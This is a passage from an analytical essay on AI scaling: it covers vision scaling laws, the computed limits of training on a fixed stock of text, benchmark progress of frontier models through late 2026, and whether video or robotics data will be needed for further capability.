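| | Tong and colleagues | Khandelwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | Lists of features from SigLIP 2 | Codes from a vocabulary of 131,000 |
| Training task | Remove noise from a whole image | Predict the next code |
| Visual training data | Video and captioned images | Captioned images |
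| Vision loss covers | Image features | Image codes and caption words |
| Parameters counted | Those each token uses | All of them |

The type of token may matter most. Tong and colleagues' model used SigLIP 2's pretrained features, so much of the learning was done before its training began. Khandelwal and colleagues' model had to predict codes that also carry fine detail such as texture. It isn't clear which type needs more data, and nobody has compared the two in the same training setup.

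Khandelwal and colleagues' vision result is also hard to interpret because their vision loss includes the words of the captions, which could make vision's scaling look more balanced, like that of text. An earlier study they cite, which used models without experts, also found roughly balanced scaling, with exponents of 0.53 for model size and 0.47 for data. According to Tong and colleagues, the models in that study took in images but produced only text. So vision may appear to need more data than text does mainly when the model has to produce images, as learning from video usually requires.

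Khandelwal and colleagues tested their formula on three further runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and eight of nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured loss. This is good evidence that the formula holds for their own setup at slightly larger sizes. They warn that a different tokenizer or training task could change the constants, and recommend refitting the formula rather than copying their numbers.

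Both teams measured vision loss on still images, so neither law describes video, even though Tong and colleagues had video in their training data. Most of the next frame in a video is already visible in the current one, which leaves only the motion and whatever enters the picture to predict, whereas every patch of a still image is new. Video could therefore be much less demanding than photographs, because so many of its tokens are very easy to predict. It could also be more demanding, because the interesting events are rare and a model may need thousands of hours of video to encounter enough of them. Khandelwal and colleagues leave long video to future work.

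## What the record of frontier models says about future capability

Developers who have used up the good text can still improve their models for a while by making them larger, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In their toy model, the text stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens while the language models grow. The gains stop after reaching, at most, what a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve if used in the ideal way.

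### How far larger models would go

The corrected Chinchilla constants give nearly the same answer. The compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2.7×10^28 FLOP. Its predicted loss exceeds the floor by:

482.01/(1.5×10^13)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3×10^14)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0126 + 0.0106 = 0.0232

However large the model, its loss stays at least 0.0106 above the floor. A developer with unlimited text could reach that level with about 83 times the original compute. Here is what a developer with fixed text would get for each increase:

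| Increase in compute, all spent on a larger model | Increase that would do the same with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7-fold |
| 100-fold | 25-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 46-fold |
| No limit | 83-fold |

The first tenfold increase loses little of its value, but after that a developer pays more and more for each improvement.

The toy model is probably too optimistic, because it treats all 300 trillion tokens as new text. In practice they would be about 100 trillion good, distinct tokens used three times, and large models overfit on repeated text. By Lovelace and colleagues' formula, the penalty for a model with ten times the parameters would be 2 × 0.023 × 1.5, or 0.069, ten times what the model gains from its size. Their formula comes from small models, so the exact figure is unreliable at this scale. A developer could avoid the penalty by training only once on the 100 trillion distinct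 tokens. But then even a model of unlimited size would gain only as much as a ninefold increase in compute would give with unlimited text.

### How close the limit is

Text would become the limit at about 5×10^28 FLOP, a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models of 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. How long it takes to close the gap depends on how fast the largest training runs grow:

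years = log(1,000) ÷ log(growth per year)

At the fourfold annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite, closing the gap takes five years, or until late 2028 if we count from the end of 2023. A slower rate may be more realistic now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, closing the gap takes seven and a half years, until mid-2031. Developers can outpace chip sales by using a larger share of their chips for one training run, but only for a while.

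If training compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023, the largest run of late 2026 used about 3×10^27 FLOP. The limit would then be 16 times higher, which would take two years to reach at fourfold annual growth and three at 2.5-fold. Developers who overtrain by a factor of five would reach the limit at 6×10^27 FLOP, about six months after late 2026 if compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

Reinforcement learning now takes some of the compute, though, and it doesn't use up web text. If it took half of a training run's compute, text would run short at twice the total compute.

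Models released by late 2026 probably predate the limit on training text, unless their developers overtrained heavily. Fast progress up to then therefore doesn't refute Epoch AI's forecast.

### The record since December 2024

The broadest measure of progress since Sutskever's NeurIPS talk is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. These are some of the models that led it:

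| Release | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

The last figure comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from a slightly different edition of the index. The top score rose by about 23 points in less than 21 months between o1 and Astra, or roughly 14 points a year.

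Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the pace of improvement rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in the length of task AI agents can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. It reports a rise of 14 points a year since the first of them appeared, against 6 for other models. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because it mostly compares an earlier period with a later one. The series for other models starts in 2023 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

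Scores on individual tests have risen even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which no frontier model had reached 1% in March 2026. That run used context-management features designed by OpenAI. With the standard setup of ARC Prize, which runs the test, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large gain in six months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, of 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier.

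There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves with experience. The results in July suggested that models struggle to do this.

### What developers credit

Developers say much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares each score with the average:

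advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts

If 4 of 16 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The method needs problems and a checker but very little human text, because nobody has to write example solutions.

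Synthetic data is another source of improvement. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay by lvwerra on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes two ways to make it useful: checking the results, as in reinforcement learning, and giving the model a real document to work from. When lvwerra asked Claude for stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Including a different encyclopedia article in each prompt would add variety. For mathematics, the Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens, including synthetic text. That is only about 1% of the estimated stock of good, distinct text, but it is concentrated on one subject. Villalobos and colleagues also cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

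Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. Pairs of closely related models in Epoch AI's table give a rough idea of what reasoning and extra computation are worth:

| Model | Standard version | Version that reasons or computes more | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
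| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The first two rows are the most informative. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3, and the two Qwen models also share their pretraining. The gains in these rows equal five or six months of progress at the current pace, and they came without any new pretraining text. In the last two rows, the gains are within the margin of error.

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When each attempt at a task takes less compute, reinforcement learning benefits as well as users, because a model has to generate every attempt it learns from.

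### Why the record can't separate the causes

The step from ordinary models to reasoning models explains only part of the rise, because the top score has gone up by another 23 points since o1, which already reasoned at length. More reinforcement learning could account for the later gain, but so could better pretraining data, larger models or improved architectures. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much each contributed.

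Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates gains from more training compute from gains due to better software. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But it attributes any gain that compute doesn't explain to better software, so the estimate doesn't show how much came from cleaner text, synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

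Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand has a 1.6% chance. Better pretraining can raise the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, which makes far more problems useful for reinforcement learning. A gain that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore depend heavily on the text used in pretraining.

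Reinforcement learning also produces training data. lvwerra points out that once one model has learned a skill through reinforcement learning, developers can train other models on its written solutions, as DeepSeek did when it trained small models on R1's solutions. Developers increasingly include such solutions in pretraining data. lvwerra concludes that data is still the bottleneck and that reinforcement learning may mostly be a way to produce it.

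A developer could separate the causes by pretraining several models on different amounts of text, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and checking whether the gap between them shrank. The largest developers can afford to do this at a useful scale, and some probably have done it privately.

### Where video would matter most

Video is least useful for mathematics and programming, because proofs and programs are already text and a computer can check many of them. Programming also has an unusually complete written record. lvwerra counts 28 million public code repositories, with over a billion commits (saved changes) a year, so a model can learn how people fix programs as well as what finished ones look like. Lee's figures show how capable models can become with this kind of data, with Astra scoring 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version.

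Science is a harder case because papers report what worked and usually leave out the failed experiments and the adjustments to the equipment. lvwerra thinks models will lag here until someone records how the work is done. Video of laboratory work could supply part of that record, though instrument logs would often be more precise.

Screen recordings would help a model learn to operate software by sight, since they show where people click and what happens next. But developers may not need many recordings, because a model can practise on real software, which responds correctly every time, and a program can often check whether the model filled in a form properly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

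Driving is a better use for video. A car with cameras can record the driver's steering and braking along with the picture, so developers don't have to infer those actions. Also, the rare events that matter most are too dangerous to stage.

Video has looked most necessary in robotics, where general-purpose models have recently surprised people. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a setup in which the robot sends its camera images and sensor readings over the internet to a model such as Claude, which sends back commands. Researchers had objected that language models were too slow for this and lacked spatial and physical understanding. Isola thinks those limits are "starting to melt away", but wrote in September 2026 that robots controlled this way were still far less capable than dedicated systems.

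Two months later, that was no longer generally true on at least one simulated test. The test, RoboDojo, has a model control a two-armed robot from camera images. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. The company adds that the model's skill with physical robots improved even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained for.

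This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can acquire physical skills without the large video-training programmes described earlier. However, it comes from a developer's report on its own model, and success in a simulator may not carry over to a real kitchen. Fable was also not a text-only model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, and better vision could explain part of a jump on a test that uses camera images. A model that has not trained on a particular task may still have trained extensively on other robots or on video.

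Outsiders can't tell how much video developers used to train any of these models or Gemini. There seems to be no public evidence that training on video made a frontier model better at reasoning. Developers may have such evidence, or they may use video mainly so that their models can answer questions about video.

### What would count against each view

The best argument for LeCun's view that AI must learn from the world starts with knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how a full cup feels when it begins to slip. Villalobos and colleagues, who expect text limits to be overcome, agree in part. They write that models will probably need to learn from interacting with the world at some point if they are to go beyond what people know about it. The weak results on the board game are also consistent with this view, since people learn games largely by playing them.

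LeCun's view implies that models built mainly on language will keep failing at ordinary physical jobs in unfamiliar places, however well they do in mathematics. If a model trained on text and still images, with practice only in simulators, could clear tables in strangers' homes as reliably as a person, that would be strong evidence against him. Fable's RoboDojo score is a step toward such a result, but it can't settle the question while Anthropic keeps the training data secret, because LeCun could reply that the model had learned from video.

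Epoch AI argues that human text can't sustain scaling beyond this decade but that developers will find a way around the limit. Part of the reasoning is that laboratories spend far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck, and they expect the extra effort to produce some solutions that work.

Falling compute requirements also support this view. If the sixfold annual reduction in compute came equally from smaller models and fewer tokens, the text needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, every year, the same rate at which training datasets have historically grown. An older estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts the compute reduction at only 2.5-fold, which would reduce the need for text by a factor of 1.6. Nobody knows how much of either reduction comes from using less text, so this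 shows only that the reductions could be large enough.

The expectation would look wrong if capability levelled off as training runs approached 5×10^28 FLOP while compute and spending on data kept growing. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity wouldn't count against it. The other half of the position would fail if developers were still getting large gains from new human text well into the 2030s.

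Others think text and reinforcement learning will be enough, with images added so that the model can see. They can point to two years of rapid progress, to the gain DeepSeek got without new pretraining text, and now to robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. Albert's remark doesn't rule out video, since a giant video model would also be a general method.

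The strongest argument for this position is that a simulator can check physical tasks as a test suite checks code. A model that has learned from text what a tidy kitchen looks like could then train in the simulator until it can tidy a kitchen itself. If that is right, general-purpose models should overtake dedicated systems on real robots within a few years, without extensive training on video.

Isola notes that models controlling robots over the internet are slow between commands, so they would struggle to catch a falling cup. Developers could get around this delay by having a small, fast model on the robot handle reflexes. There would be stronger evidence against the claim that text and reinforcement learning are enough if robots kept failing at jobs that depend on weight and contact while programming scores continued to climb. The claim would also be hard to defend for robotics, even if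 it held for mathematics, if a controlled experiment found that video pretraining gave a robot a large advantage over the same compute spent on text and simulated practice.
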